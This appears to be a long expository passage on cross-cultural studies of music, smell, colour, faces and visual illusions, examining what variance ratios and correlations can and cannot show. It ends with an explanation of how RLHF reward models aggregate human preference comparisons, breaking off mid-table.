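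$$\sigma^2_y=\sigma^2_S+\sigma^2_P+\sigma^2_C+\sigma^2_e$$

The ratio $\sigma^2_P/\sigma^2_C$ is the variance among people within a country divided by the variance between countries. Because variance is squared, a ratio of 10:1 means that people typically differ from their country's average about three times as much as country averages differ from the world average.

### Feelings about songs in 189 countries

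The largest study to use this method on music is *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (Yurdum, Simson and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2019 and August 2026, 124,394 listeners in 189 countries played a game called *What's Your Musical Style?* on a research website. They heard short excerpts drawn from 276 popular songs, which were hits on the American charts between 1951 and 2019, and from archive recordings of 118 unfamiliar songs. The unfamiliar songs came from 86 mostly small-scale societies, whose members sang them to dance, soothe a baby, heal the sick or express love.

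After each excerpt, listeners rated how strongly it had made them feel three emotions, which the program picked at random from a list of 25 that included "joyful", "tearful" and "dreamy". The researchers condensed the 25 emotions into two dimensions, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how energetic it is). Listeners also rated how much they liked each song, but the researchers did not analyse those ratings, so the results are only indirect evidence of what music people like.

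To measure agreement, the researchers averaged each country's ratings of each song, then correlated these averages for every pair of countries with at least 400 listeners. They used the formula above to estimate the variance ratios.

| Measure | Popular songs | Unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between countries, valence | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Median correlation between countries, arousal | 0.93 | 0.94 |
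| Within-country to between-country variance, valence | 12:1 | 33:1 |
| Within-country to between-country variance, arousal | 10:1 | 27:1 |

Listeners in different countries largely agreed about which songs felt energetic and which felt calm. They also agreed about which felt pleasant, though less closely for the hits. Grouping listeners by native language instead of country gave similar results.

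For the popular songs, Yurdum and colleagues also found that valence varied 4 times as much between songs as between countries, and arousal 77 times as much. Together with the ratios in the table, this means that valence varied about three times as much between people as between songs, while arousal varied nearly eight times as much between songs as between people. How energetic listeners feel therefore depends mostly on the song, while how pleasant the feeling is depends more on the listener.

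Surprisingly, listeners in different countries agreed more about unfamiliar songs than about popular ones. The researchers suggest that cultural differences may shrink when everyone is equally unfamiliar with the music. They add that lullabies and dance songs may work because they reliably produce certain feelings. Another possible explanation is statistical. Each unfamiliar song received about 22,700 ratings and each popular one about 2,900, and averaging more ratings reduces noise, which raises correlations.

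The high correlations also depend partly on how the researchers processed the data. Each listener rated only 3 of the 25 emotions per song, so a statistical procedure filled in the rest from patterns in the other answers. Without that step, and with nine emotion categories instead of two dimensions, the median correlation between countries was 0.39 for popular songs and 0.62 for unfamiliar ones. The researchers think this approach probably gives a lower limit. Correcting for noise raised the correlation for unfamiliar songs to 0.77, which is still substantial agreement.

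### Who plays an English-language game

Everyone took part in English. Of the listeners who rated the unfamiliar songs, 36% were from the United States, 49% spoke English as their first language, and the median age was 22. Many of them have probably heard similar music, which could explain some of their agreement.

Yurdum and colleagues reply that their listeners were not all alike, since country and language had statistically significant effects. They also found that the emotion ratings from the English-language game predicted how people in a separate dataset had judged what the same songs were for. Those people included native speakers of other languages and members of three fairly isolated small-scale societies. The researchers still accept that testing only in English may have reduced the cultural differences they found.

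The first reply is weak because, with about 3.5 million ratings, even a tiny difference between countries would be statistically significant. The second is better because it includes people quite unlike the main sample, but it compares a feeling with a judgement about a song's purpose. A listener can recognise a lullaby without feeling soothed, much as the Tsimane' can hear consonant notes blend without preferring them.

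### What a ratio can hide

Even a perfect sample of the world's peoples would not make a high ratio proof of universality. Imagine 100 groups of equal size. In 99 of them, people prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones by one point on average, and in the last they have no preference. Within every group, individuals vary around the average with a variance of 1. The average over all groups is 0.99, so the variance between groups is

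$$0.99\times(1-0.99)^2+0.01\times(0-0.99)^2=0.0099$$

The ratio of within-group to between-group variance is 1 to 0.0099, or about 100:1. That is three times the highest ratio in the table above, even though one entire group lacks the preference. If ten of the 100 groups lacked it, the ratio would be 11:1, about what the emotion study found for popular songs. If half the groups did, it would still be 4:1.

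The ratio instead measures how much knowing someone's group helps predict their preference. It hardly helps for a person drawn at random from the 100 groups, because that person almost certainly comes from one of the 99 similar groups. It helps a great deal for a person from the remaining group, whose average is about ten between-group standard deviations below the mean. That difference would be obvious in a plot of the group averages.

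A median correlation has the same weakness. One hundred groups make 4,950 pairs, and only 99 include the exceptional group, so that group could disagree with all the others and barely change the median.

The model in the emotion study also can't represent disagreement between countries about particular songs, because its country term is a country's average over all songs. If listeners in one country give fifths a 4 and tritones a 2, and listeners in another do the reverse, both countries average 3. The variance between them is then zero, and their disagreement is included in the residual. To capture it, the model would need an extra term for every combination of song and country.

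Yurdum and colleagues checked their model on data from weather stations around the world, and it gave very different results than it did for the music ratings, as it should. But climates differ in their averages, which is the only kind of difference the country term measures. The correlations are better evidence of shared responses, because two countries with opposite tastes would have a correlation of −1.

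So the emotion study and the field experiments can both be right. People in villages without electricity don't play English-language games online, and including a few hundred of them would hardly have changed the ratios. The studies also measured different things. Whole songs differ in speed, loudness and voice, so a listener who has no preference between a fifth and a tritone may still find a fast dance song exciting. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* (2025), which describes an enlarged version of the collection that supplied the unfamiliar songs, accepts both kinds of finding. It treats people's ability to understand one another's songs as a sign of what is basic to human musicality, and differences in the preference for consonance as a sign that cultural evolution may shape taste.

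### The rhythms people expect

In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by reporting each group separately. Their rhythm experiment tested 923 people in 39 groups across 15 countries. The groups included students in several countries, Tsimane' villagers, San musicians in Botswana, and drummers and village dancers in Mali.

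Each participant heard three clicks repeating in a two-second cycle. A computer chose the first rhythm's gaps at random, for example 620, 480 and 900 milliseconds. The participant tapped along for ten cycles, and the computer averaged the taps and played the result back as the next rhythm to copy. Over five rounds, small errors in a consistent direction added up, so this example might end near 500, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, a ratio of 1:1:2. The researchers started from many random rhythms to map where a group's taps tended to end up. They call this map a prior, meaning the rhythms people are inclined to hear before any sound arrives.

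The method needs few instructions, so it largely avoids the need to translate words such as "pleasant". It also doesn't assume that simple ratios matter, so a group's taps could have settled on any rhythm or spread evenly over all possible rhythms.

They did neither. In every group, the taps clustered near rhythms with small whole-number ratios, but how strongly they favoured each rhythm varied.

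| Ratio | Gaps in milliseconds | Where the rhythm was prominent |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 667, 667, 667 | Every group |
| 1:1:2 | 500, 500, 1,000 | Every group |
| 3:3:2 | 750, 750, 500 | Musicians and dancers in African and Afro-diasporic traditions, including jazz |
| 2:2:3 | 571, 571, 857 | Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana |
| 7:2:3 | 1,167, 333, 500 | Groups in Mali |

These differences follow local music closely. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers in the Malian village of Sagele, and it appeared in 46% of the excerpts from the researchers' recordings of the village's repertoire. Some Malian drummers recognised 7:2:3 during the experiment and named the dance it comes from, the Maraka.

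Language doesn't explain the pattern, because drummers, dancers and students in Mali speak nearly the same set of languages but had clearly different priors. People don't need to play the music themselves either. In South Korea, Japan and the United States, musicians who play Western music had much the same priors as students who don't play. Jacoby and colleagues also cite earlier work in which American and Turkish adults differed in their sensitivity to 2:2:3 but infants did not, so Americans may lose a sensitivity they don't use.

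In Norenzayan and Heine's scheme, the two simplest rhythms come close to a functional universal, because every group uses them to organise what it hears, though some do so more readily than others. But the experiment didn't measure liking, and people may not prefer the rhythms they find easy to tap. It also doesn't establish an innate bias. The researchers can't rule out that people absorb these rhythms from the music around them, and that this music has simple ratios for another reason, such as the regular way bodies move.

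The study also found that students and online participants in different countries had more similar priors than other people in the same countries did. Their priors were also closer to those of American students than the remaining groups' priors were. If feelings about songs follow the same pattern, an online game will make countries look more alike than they are, and Yurdum and colleagues' ratios are probably too high as estimates for humanity, by an unknown amount.

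### What people sing

Researchers can also look for regularities in the music itself. For *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019), Mehr, Singh and colleagues searched a database of anthropologists' writings on 315 societies. They found music in 309, and other documents described music in the remaining six. They then analysed 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. The descriptions varied mainly in how formal, lively and religious the occasion was, and this variation was about six times as large within societies as between them.

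Even so, in the same data, about a third of the societies differed significantly from the world average on each of these three dimensions. Mehr and colleagues suspect that the most extreme societies appear extreme partly because anthropologists have written the least about them.

The same project collected the 118 recordings later used as the unfamiliar songs in the emotion study. Thirty expert listeners judged whether each song had a tonal centre, a note that sounds like home, and they said yes 98% of the time. In the transcribed melodies, three small intervals (a repeated note, a major second and a minor third) made up 73% of all moves from one note to the next. The tritone was the rarest, at 0.2%. In the rhythms, 86% of pairs of neighbouring notes had durations in a ratio of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1.

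The tritone may be rare in these songs for reasons other than a worldwide dislike of its sound. The notes are sung one after another, so they don't beat against each other. Wide leaps take effort, but this can't be the full explanation, because the fifth is wider and more common. The choice of scale is a better candidate. The five-note scale on the black keys of a piano contains no tritone, so someone who sings in it will never produce one, whatever they think of the sound. Such scales may be common because they are easy to sing in tune or because people like them. The transcribers' musical training may also have influenced how they wrote down unfamiliar music. As Mehr and colleagues point out, the analysis doesn't show how the singers' own communities hear these songs.

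*Melodic Universals Emerge or Are Sustained Through Cultural Evolution* (2021) argues that features found in most of the world's music can arise when culture amplifies small biases in human thinking, much as in McBride's feedback loop. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose each new singer who learns a song has a 5% chance of turning a tritone leap into a fifth and a 0.1% chance of doing the reverse. After enough generations, the share of fifths among these leaps settles at

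$$\frac{5}{5+0.1}\approx 98\%$$

Yet nineteen out of twenty singers reproduce the tritone accurately, and the error could come from memory or muscle control rather than preference.

Mehr and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of recordings from the *Garland Encyclopedia of World Music*, which found that words, the chest voice and a regular beat occur in most songs in each of nine world regions. They object that the encyclopedia's editors did not choose the recordings as a representative sample, so the result may not hold for humanity in general. Every feature in the analysis had exceptions. Coders heard the harmony as rough in an estimated 20 to 30% of music with voices or instruments moving together.

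In *The Exceptions and the Rules in Global Musical Diversity*, Passmore and Savage (2023) look for such exceptions. They score almost 6,000 songs from more than 1,000 societies by how rare each song's features are in its region, then examine the most unusual songs individually. This complements variance ratios, which give a single exceptional group almost no weight.

In the Garland recordings, all-male performances also outnumber all-female ones in all nine regions. Listeners everywhere might prefer to hear men, but a likelier explanation is that many societies have restricted women from performing.

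## Smell, sight and matching between senses

Culture may affect musical preferences more than other preferences, because musicians choose the intervals that the next generation grows up hearing, while nobody chooses how fish smells or what colour the sky is. Researchers have also tested responses to smells, colours and pictures in small-scale societies, and their results help to show whether music is the only area in which people across cultures perceive things similarly but prefer different things.

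### Ten smells in nine communities

In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) tested 225 people in nine communities outside the West, from hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Thailand and Malaysia to office workers in Mexico City. Each person sniffed ten pens, each containing a single kind of molecule, and ranked them from most to least pleasant. The researchers used rankings because some of the communities don't use number scales.

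The molecule accounted for 41% of the variance in the rankings, culture for 6% and individuals for 54% (the figures are rounded). The individual share includes chance and mistakes as well as personal taste.

Everyone assigns the same ten ranks, so every person and every community has the same average. The culture share therefore measures only how much communities disagree about particular smells, for example if one ranks vanilla high and another ranks it low. The worldwide study of feelings about songs had no term for this kind of disagreement, so the smell study is stronger in that respect. The smell study is also unlikely to have missed a large cultural effect. When the researchers simulated communities with entirely different tastes, the same calculation gave a culture share of 41%. When they shuffled people between communities at random, it gave 2%, so about a third of the actual 6% may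 be chance.

The communities' average rankings of the smells had a mean correlation of 0.82 with one another, but individuals agreed much less. The reported figures imply that two people from the same community put a given pair of smells in the same order about 66% of the time, and two people from different communities about 64%, compared with 50% by chance. Communities' averages can be very similar even when their members often disagree, because averaging cancels out personal tastes.

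The best evidence that the shared part depends on the molecules comes from a model that predicted rankings from chemical structure alone. Arshamian and colleagues trained it on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules and had it rank the ten test smells. In every community, its ranking matched the average at least as well as a typical member's did. The Maniq, hunter-gatherers in Thailand, were the exception to the general agreement, agreeing little with other communities or with each other. They understood the ranking task when they did it with pictures, but the researchers suspected that humidity had spoiled some of the smells.

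In Karolinska Institutet's announcement (2022), Arshamian said that molecular structure "explains why we like or dislike a certain smell". But the paper leaves open whether people are born with these preferences or learn them from experiences that everyone has, which may begin in the womb.

### Two kinds of cultural difference

In *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) found a larger role for culture. They had 582 people rate 15 smells, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Tsimane' villagers, Yali gardeners from the highlands of New Guinea, and people in Poland and Malaysia. Differences between the smells explained 14% of the variance in ratings, and differences between the societies explained 7%.

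The 6% measures disagreement about particular smells, while the 7% measures how much each society liked the 15 smells overall, which a ranking can't show. Other researchers have quoted the two figures together as though the second study had confirmed the first. When Sorokowski's team added disagreement about particular smells to their model, the share it explained rose from 21% to 28%. Culture, counted both ways, therefore explained about 14%, as much as the smells themselves.

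On a scale from 0 to 100, the Hadza rated the smells 29 on average and the Poles 55. The Hadza had used a simpler three-point scale, but so had the Yali, who averaged 54, so the scale can't fully explain the gap. Familiarity may be part of it. After the researchers allowed for how well people said they knew each smell, the Hadza average was almost the same as the Malaysian one. In the four societies that rated familiarity, it alone explained 37% of the variance, more than smell and society together (33%). This doesn't prove that familiarity causes liking, because liking a smell may also make people remember it better or feel that they know it.

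The Yali were the exception among the five societies. Their preferences did not correlate significantly with those of any other group, and they liked onion far more than anyone else did. With 15 smells, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be significant, so the Yali may still have agreed with the others to some extent. Even disgust may vary between cultures. Sorokowski and colleagues mention that the US military tried to develop a universal stink bomb but failed to find a smell that all ethnic groups considered repulsive.

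### Profiles of 909 people

Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, looked beyond pleasantness. People in 16 regions, nearly all represented by one city each, rated eight smells on 12 scales, including "pleasant", "intense", "edible" and "burnt". The researchers turned each person's ratings into a profile with one number per scale:

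$$F_{mj}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(p_{mij}-\bar{p}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $p_{mij}$ is person $m$'s rating of smell $i$ on scale $j$, and $\bar{p}_{ij}$ is all participants' average rating of that smell on that scale. A person whose number for "pleasant" is above zero found the eight smells more pleasant overall than the average participant did.

Region explained 9.6% of the variance in these profiles, and 8.2% in a second kind based on how different each person found each pair of smells. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 6% in the ranking study, because the denominators differ. The 9.6% is a share of the differences between people, since subtracting the average removes everything the participants had in common. If we remove the 41% due to the molecule from the ranking study, culture accounts for about 10% of the remaining variance. Drnovsek and colleagues conclude that people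 perceive smells quite similarly around the world. That may be true, but we can't infer it from the 9.6%, because the calculation leaves out what people share.

Region explained 17% of the variance in ratings of intensity but only 8% in ratings of pleasantness. This seems to reverse the pattern in music, where listeners perceive the music similarly but differ in what they like. However, each number is an average over eight smells. High intensity ratings in one city could also mean either that smells seem stronger to people there or that they tend to mark any intensity scale high.

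### The same order with different strength

The newest of these studies, *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2026), included children. Its 394 participants, aged 3 to 81, were Hadza, Dani from the New Guinea highlands, Pakistanis from the outskirts of Lahore and Scots from Stirling. They rated 11 smells, mostly of food. The four groups ranked the smells in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between two groups, but their ratings differed significantly. All four groups put fish last, but the Hadza gave it an average of 48.5 out of 100 and the Pakistanis 14.

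These results are compatible because a rank correlation ignores everything except order. Suppose that smell $i$ has a pleasantness $s_i$ and that group $k$ gives it an average rating of

$$r_{ik}=a_k+b_k s_i$$

where $a_k$ is how highly the group rates smells in general and $b_k$ is how far apart it spreads its ratings. As long as $b_k$ is positive in every group, all the groups produce the same order and every rank correlation is 1. One group could still like nearly all the smells and another nearly none, or one could feel strongly about them and another hardly care. If researchers had asked the Tsimane' to rank chords instead of rating them, a barely noticeable leaning towards fifths would have looked the same as the strong American preference.

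The Hadza were divided over the smell of fish, which all four groups ranked last. They answered on a three-point scale, which the researchers converted to 0, 50 and 100. Their average was 48.5 and the standard deviation was 47.9, close to the maximum possible, which means that about 44% liked the smell, 47% disliked it and very few were unsure. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Hadza who live closer to Lake Eyasi may eat more fish, but they didn't record what people ate.

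Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, compared how Israelis and recent immigrants from rural Ethiopia rated 22 scented oils. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 but differed significantly for seven oils. The Ethiopians chose the ends of the scale more often, and the researchers had found it hard to explain the scale to them, so some of the differences in degree may reflect how people used the scale rather than how they perceived the smells. The team had also tuned a set of chemical sensors to Israeli ratings. Relative to how closely each group's members agreed among themselves, the sensors predicted the Ethiopian ratings about as well as the Israeli ones.

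Researchers can correct for differences in how people use a rating scale by subtracting each person's average from their ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings. But this also removes any real difference between someone who enjoys most smells and someone who enjoys few. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which kind of difference they have removed.

Kowal and colleagues expected people to disagree more as they grew older and gained more experience of their own culture's food. They found no clear effect of age, and three- to seven-year-olds disagreed about as much as adults did. This could mean the preferences are mostly innate, or that children learn them before age three. The researchers lean towards early learning, because flavours from a mother's diet reach the womb and breast milk.

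However, spread within an age group measures cultural learning only indirectly. A more direct test is whether differences between cultures in how they rate particular smells change with age, and they did (p = 0.017). The researchers think unusually high Hadza ratings caused this result. It is too weak to show that culture gradually shapes preferences, but it also means we can't conclude that age has no effect.

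As in the earlier study, people preferred smells they said they knew, and familiarity explained 13.5% of the variance. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people agreed more about the three most pleasant smells than about the three least pleasant. This differs from music, where the best evidence for a shared response is a dislike of roughness. But the least pleasant smells were fish, garlic and butter, which many people eat, so faeces or rotting meat would be a fairer test of whether disgust is more widely shared than enjoyment.

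### Two lines that look unequal

Research on illusions tests what people see, and researchers can check the answers with a ruler. The Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't involve liking, so it is evidence only about whether people perceive the same thing.

*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1966) describes a study in which nearly 2,000 people looked at 12 drawings of two lines with arrowheads and said which line was longer. The lines' true lengths varied from drawing to drawing. People scored higher the more often they chose the line that the arrowheads make look longer. Groups the researchers classed as European scored higher than the others, and scores tended to be higher where there were more rectangular buildings.

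The usual explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is based on the corners of rooms and buildings. At the far corner of a room, the edges at the top and bottom spread outwards like the fins of the line that looks longer. At the near corner of a building, they slope back like the fins of the line that looks shorter. People who grow up among such corners may learn to see the first shape as farther away. If two objects take up the same space in the eye, the farther one must be larger, so the visual system makes that line look longer.

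Amir and Firestone argue that this account is almost certainly false, and they assemble five kinds of evidence against it:

- Animals see the illusion too. Guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, they chose the one whose arrowheads make it look longer to people.
- Scenes without buildings contain the same regularity. In measurements of grass, trees and hills, shapes matching the longer-looking figure tended to come from physically longer objects. Adding scenes with buildings made no difference.
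- The illusion works with curves, and even with nothing but dots.
- It works by touch. Blindfolded people who traced raised lines with a finger made an error of about 30%, compared with 28% by sight.
- Nine children in India who had been blind from birth with cataracts judged the lines within hours of first seeing clearly. All nine chose the line that other people see as longer, in every version of the test.

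Some of the cross-cultural data also contradict the explanation. Around 1900, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle. In the 1960s data, gold miners near Johannesburg were among the least susceptible, although they worked in man-made surroundings. Segall and colleagues also excluded many participants, including more than half of some groups. They excluded people who chose the illusory longer line every time, which they took as a sign of confusion, but this could have removed those who saw the illusion most strongly.

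This is strong evidence that people don't need buildings, or any particular culture, to see the illusion. It is less conclusive about whether surroundings change the illusion's strength. The nine children's answers show which line looked longer but not by how much, and an illusion that everyone has from birth could still get stronger or weaker with experience. The cross-cultural data are too inconsistent to settle that question.

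Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, have since reported large differences on other illusions between city dwellers in Britain and the United States, residents of a growing Namibian town, and people in rural Namibian villages. One was the café wall illusion, in which offset rows of dark and light tiles make level lines look tilted. They conclude that culture shapes what people see. Schooling and familiarity with printed pictures presumably also increase from village to city, so the cause may be narrower than a whole way of life, as it may be in the Tsimane' studies of consonance. These results make it risky to assume that everyone sees pictures other than the Müller-Lyer figure the same way, but they don't support the idea that buildings create the Müller-Lyer illusion.

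### Colours and faces

Colour preferences, unlike judgements of a visual illusion, cannot be correct or incorrect. *Color Preferences Are Not Universal* (Taylor, Clifford and Franklin, 2013) compared British adults with Himba adults in rural Namibia, who had little contact with global consumer culture. Researchers in industrialised countries had described some colour preferences, and some sex differences in them, as universal. The Himba showed none of these patterns, and their preferences had little in common with the British ones.

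The two groups might still have formed their preferences in the same way. According to one theory, people like the colours of objects they like, so the same mechanism could produce different favourites where the objects differ. Taylor and colleagues tested this and other explanations, using measures such as how strongly a colour stands out from its background. Each measure was related to preference very differently in the two groups, and no single model accounted for both groups' preferences. Like the Tsimane' results for consonance, these findings can refute a universal claim but don't identify a cause.

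Faces are a harder case, because some features could plausibly signal health or youth anywhere. In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived across cultures*, Zhan and colleagues (2021) generated Western European and East Asian female faces that varied in shape and complexion. Two matched groups of 40 young men, one from each background, rated how attractive each face was. The researchers inferred from each man's ratings which features made a face more or less attractive to him, rather than choosing the features in advance. Both groups found some of the same features attractive, while other preferences were specific to one group or one man. Neither group found average-looking faces the most attractive, which counts against a well-known theory of universal beauty.

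Arshamian and colleagues cite this work for estimates that culture accounts for up to 50% of the variance in judgements of attractiveness, and individual preference for around 40%. The culture figure is eight times their own figure for smell, but it is an upper estimate from young men judging women's faces. Because the women were all about 25, the experiment could not have detected a universal preference for younger faces over much older ones.

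### Rough music that sounds sour or bitter

People also match sensations across the senses, for example by calling a high note sweet. This shows what a sound means to them, not whether they can hear it or like it. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, August 2026) reports an online experiment with 117 listeners in Italy, 104 in Argentina and 140 in Japan. The team had adapted MusicGen, an AI model that turns written descriptions into music, and used it to make 100 clips from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty". Listeners rated clips from 1 to 5 on 12 scales, four of them for tastes.

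In all three countries, rougher clips sounded less sweet, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.51. The unpleasant taste that listeners connected with roughness varied by country.

| Country | Correlation of roughness with "sour" | Correlation of roughness with "bitter" |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Argentina | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Japanese listeners connected roughness with both sour and bitter tastes, but when the researchers labelled each of the 99 clips with its strongest taste, the Japanese results had 44 sour clips and only two bitter ones. The researchers define roughness as how quickly the mix of frequencies changes, which isn't quite the same as the harshness caused by beating. A second measure, based on Plomp and Levelt's curve for pairs of tones, gave a similar pattern when they pooled data from the three countries.

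Listeners in each country seem to have connected roughness with something unpleasant but chosen different words for it. This may be partly because they answered in their own languages, whose words for "sour" and "bitter" may not cover the same range of unpleasantness. The clips were also ambiguous. Only 39 of the 100 sounded most like the taste in the prompt, compared with 25 expected by chance, and listeners within each country agreed little about individual clips.

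Japanese listeners gave higher ratings on average, 2.7 compared with 2.0 in the other two countries. This difference disappeared after the researchers corrected for each person's average and spread, and they concluded that most of it came from how people used the scale. But the correction would have removed the difference even if Japanese listeners really had heard more taste in the music. Scale use is still a plausible explanation, because Japanese listeners also chose the ends of the scale much less often. The differences in how listeners matched sounds to tastes remained after the correction, so they can't be due only to some people giving higher or more extreme ratings.

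Italians and Argentines also slightly preferred the adapted model's clips to the original model's, but Japanese listeners did not. The team had first tested the adapted model in Italy, and from those results alone, the improvement would have seemed more general than it was.

### Where culture matters most

The table orders the cases from most to least dependent on culture, based on whether people in different places respond in the same direction. It also gives the strongest contrary evidence for each case.

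| Case | What people judged | Evidence that culture matters | Evidence that people share the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Liking | The Himba and the British had little in common | None of the supposedly universal patterns appeared in both groups |
| Faces | Liking | Culture may account for up to 50% of variance | Both groups found some of the same features attractive |
| Tastes of sounds | Meaning | Rough clips sounded sour in Italy and bitter in Argentina | Rough clips sounded less sweet in all three countries |
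| Smell | Liking | Nearly half of the Hadza liked fish, which most Pakistanis disliked | Culture explained 6% of variance in rankings |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Perception | The strength of the illusion varied widely in the 1960s data | Newly sighted children and several animal species see it |

The liking for consonance belongs near the top of the order, because Westerners have a strong preference for it and the Tsimane' have shown no clear preference. The dislike of roughness belongs near the bottom. People agree more about which smells they like than about which colours they like, so the order doesn't simply put perception below preference.

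The order changes with a different measure. If we measure how much the strength of a response varies, the Müller-Lyer illusion could move from the bottom to near the top, provided the 1960s data are sound. Smell would also rise, because the societies differed in how much they liked smells overall as well as in how they ranked them. If we used shares of variance, the matching of sounds to tastes would fall, because differences between countries in how people matched them explained only about 2% of the variation that the model's other terms did not explain.

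The choice of items matters as much as the choice of statistic. Arshamian and colleagues picked ten smells that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant in New York, so there were large differences for people to agree on. If the smells had differed only half as much in pleasantness, the variance due to the molecule would have fallen to a quarter, from 41 to about 10, because variance depends on the square of the differences. The parts due to culture and individuals would have stayed at 6 and 54. The molecule's share would then be about 15% and culture's about 9%, even though nobody's taste had changed. The faces covered a narrower range, since they were all of young women. Some of the gap between 6% for smell and 50% for faces may therefore come from the choice of items. Nobody has yet tested the same people on smells, colours, faces and chords with a comparable range of each.

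## How AI systems learn preferences from human ratings

AI developers use human ratings to decide what their systems will do, whereas psychologists use ratings of chords, smells and faces to describe what people like. The way developers combine ratings from people who disagree therefore affects everyone who uses the system.

AI systems usually learn human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers to the same question, and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any output by how much people would prefer it. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. They could train a music-writing system the same way, by having people compare chords instead of answers.

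### From comparisons to scores

A choice between two outputs contains no number, so developers need a formula that links scores to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing output $A$ over output $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

With equal scores, the probability that people choose $A$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$ is one point ahead and 88% if $A$ is two points ahead. Conversely, if people choose $A$ with probability $p$, the score gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

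The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. A program repeatedly makes small changes to the model to reduce the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression (a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on score differences.

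The scores have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to all of them would not change any prediction. A high score therefore means that people preferred an output to the alternatives, though they may have disliked all the options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that instructions, time pressure and culture influence raters, who may reward confident but wrong answers.

The size of a gap is also ambiguous. It is 1.39 whether every rater chooses $A$ 80% of the time or 80% of raters always choose $A$ and the rest always choose $B$.

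### What pooling hides

Suppose that 90% of raters choose a consonant chord over a dissonant one 80% of the time, and the other 10% are indifferent, as the Tsimane' seem to be. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the pooled rate is

$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.5=0.77$$

and the score gap is $\ln(0.77/0.23)\approx 1.21$.

| Raters | Actual rate of choosing the consonant chord | Gap that fits these raters | Rate the pooled model predicts |
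|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% with a preference | 80% | 1.39 | 77% |
| The 10% who are indifferent | 50% | 0 | 77% |

The model is nearly right about the majority, but it assigns the indifferent raters a clear preference they don't have. A common test, counting how many choices a reward model predicts correctly, wouldn't reveal this mistake. This model would be right 77% of the time, and a model given each rater's group would do no better, because nobody can predict the choices of indifferent people.

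If one of two equal groups chooses the consonant chord 80% of the time and the other chooses the dissonant chord 80% of the time, the pooled rate is 50% and the gap is zero, as if everyone were indifferent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same numbers to show that a model that gets both groups backwards still matches the pooled data perfectly, because it also predicts a 50:50 split overall.

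Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous forced choices fits three situations equally well: everyone chooses erratically, two camps have opposite preferences, or people have no preference and pick something because they must. Asking the same people again would reveal the opposed camps. In the paper's example, two different raters disagree half the time, but a rater who answers twice gives different answers only 32% of the time. If everyone were choosing at random, both figures would be 50%. Developers would also have to let raters answer "no preference" to distinguish indifference from erratic choice.

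Repeated questions would help much less with the indifferent 10%. In that example, two raters disagree 35.4% of the time and the same rater changes their answer 33.8% of the time, so developers would need thousands of repeated questions to detect the difference. A "no preference" option should work better if indifferent people use it. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on simulated raters.

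### When a minority cares more

Listeners who don't mind either consonant or dissonant chords lose little if a system plays them only consonant ones. Pooling ratings can do more harm when a minority cares strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning the grant benefits the average user by 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

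"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, the instructions they received, and any inconsistency in their answers. The paper proves that when hidden context influences choices and developers compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against all the others.

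Under Borda count, the option that most raters rank first can lose. If three out of five raters prefer a musical fifth to a third and a third to a tritone, while the other two rank the third first, the tritone second and the fifth last, the third wins.

| Chord | Wins against the fifth | Wins against the third | Wins against the tritone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
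| Third | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
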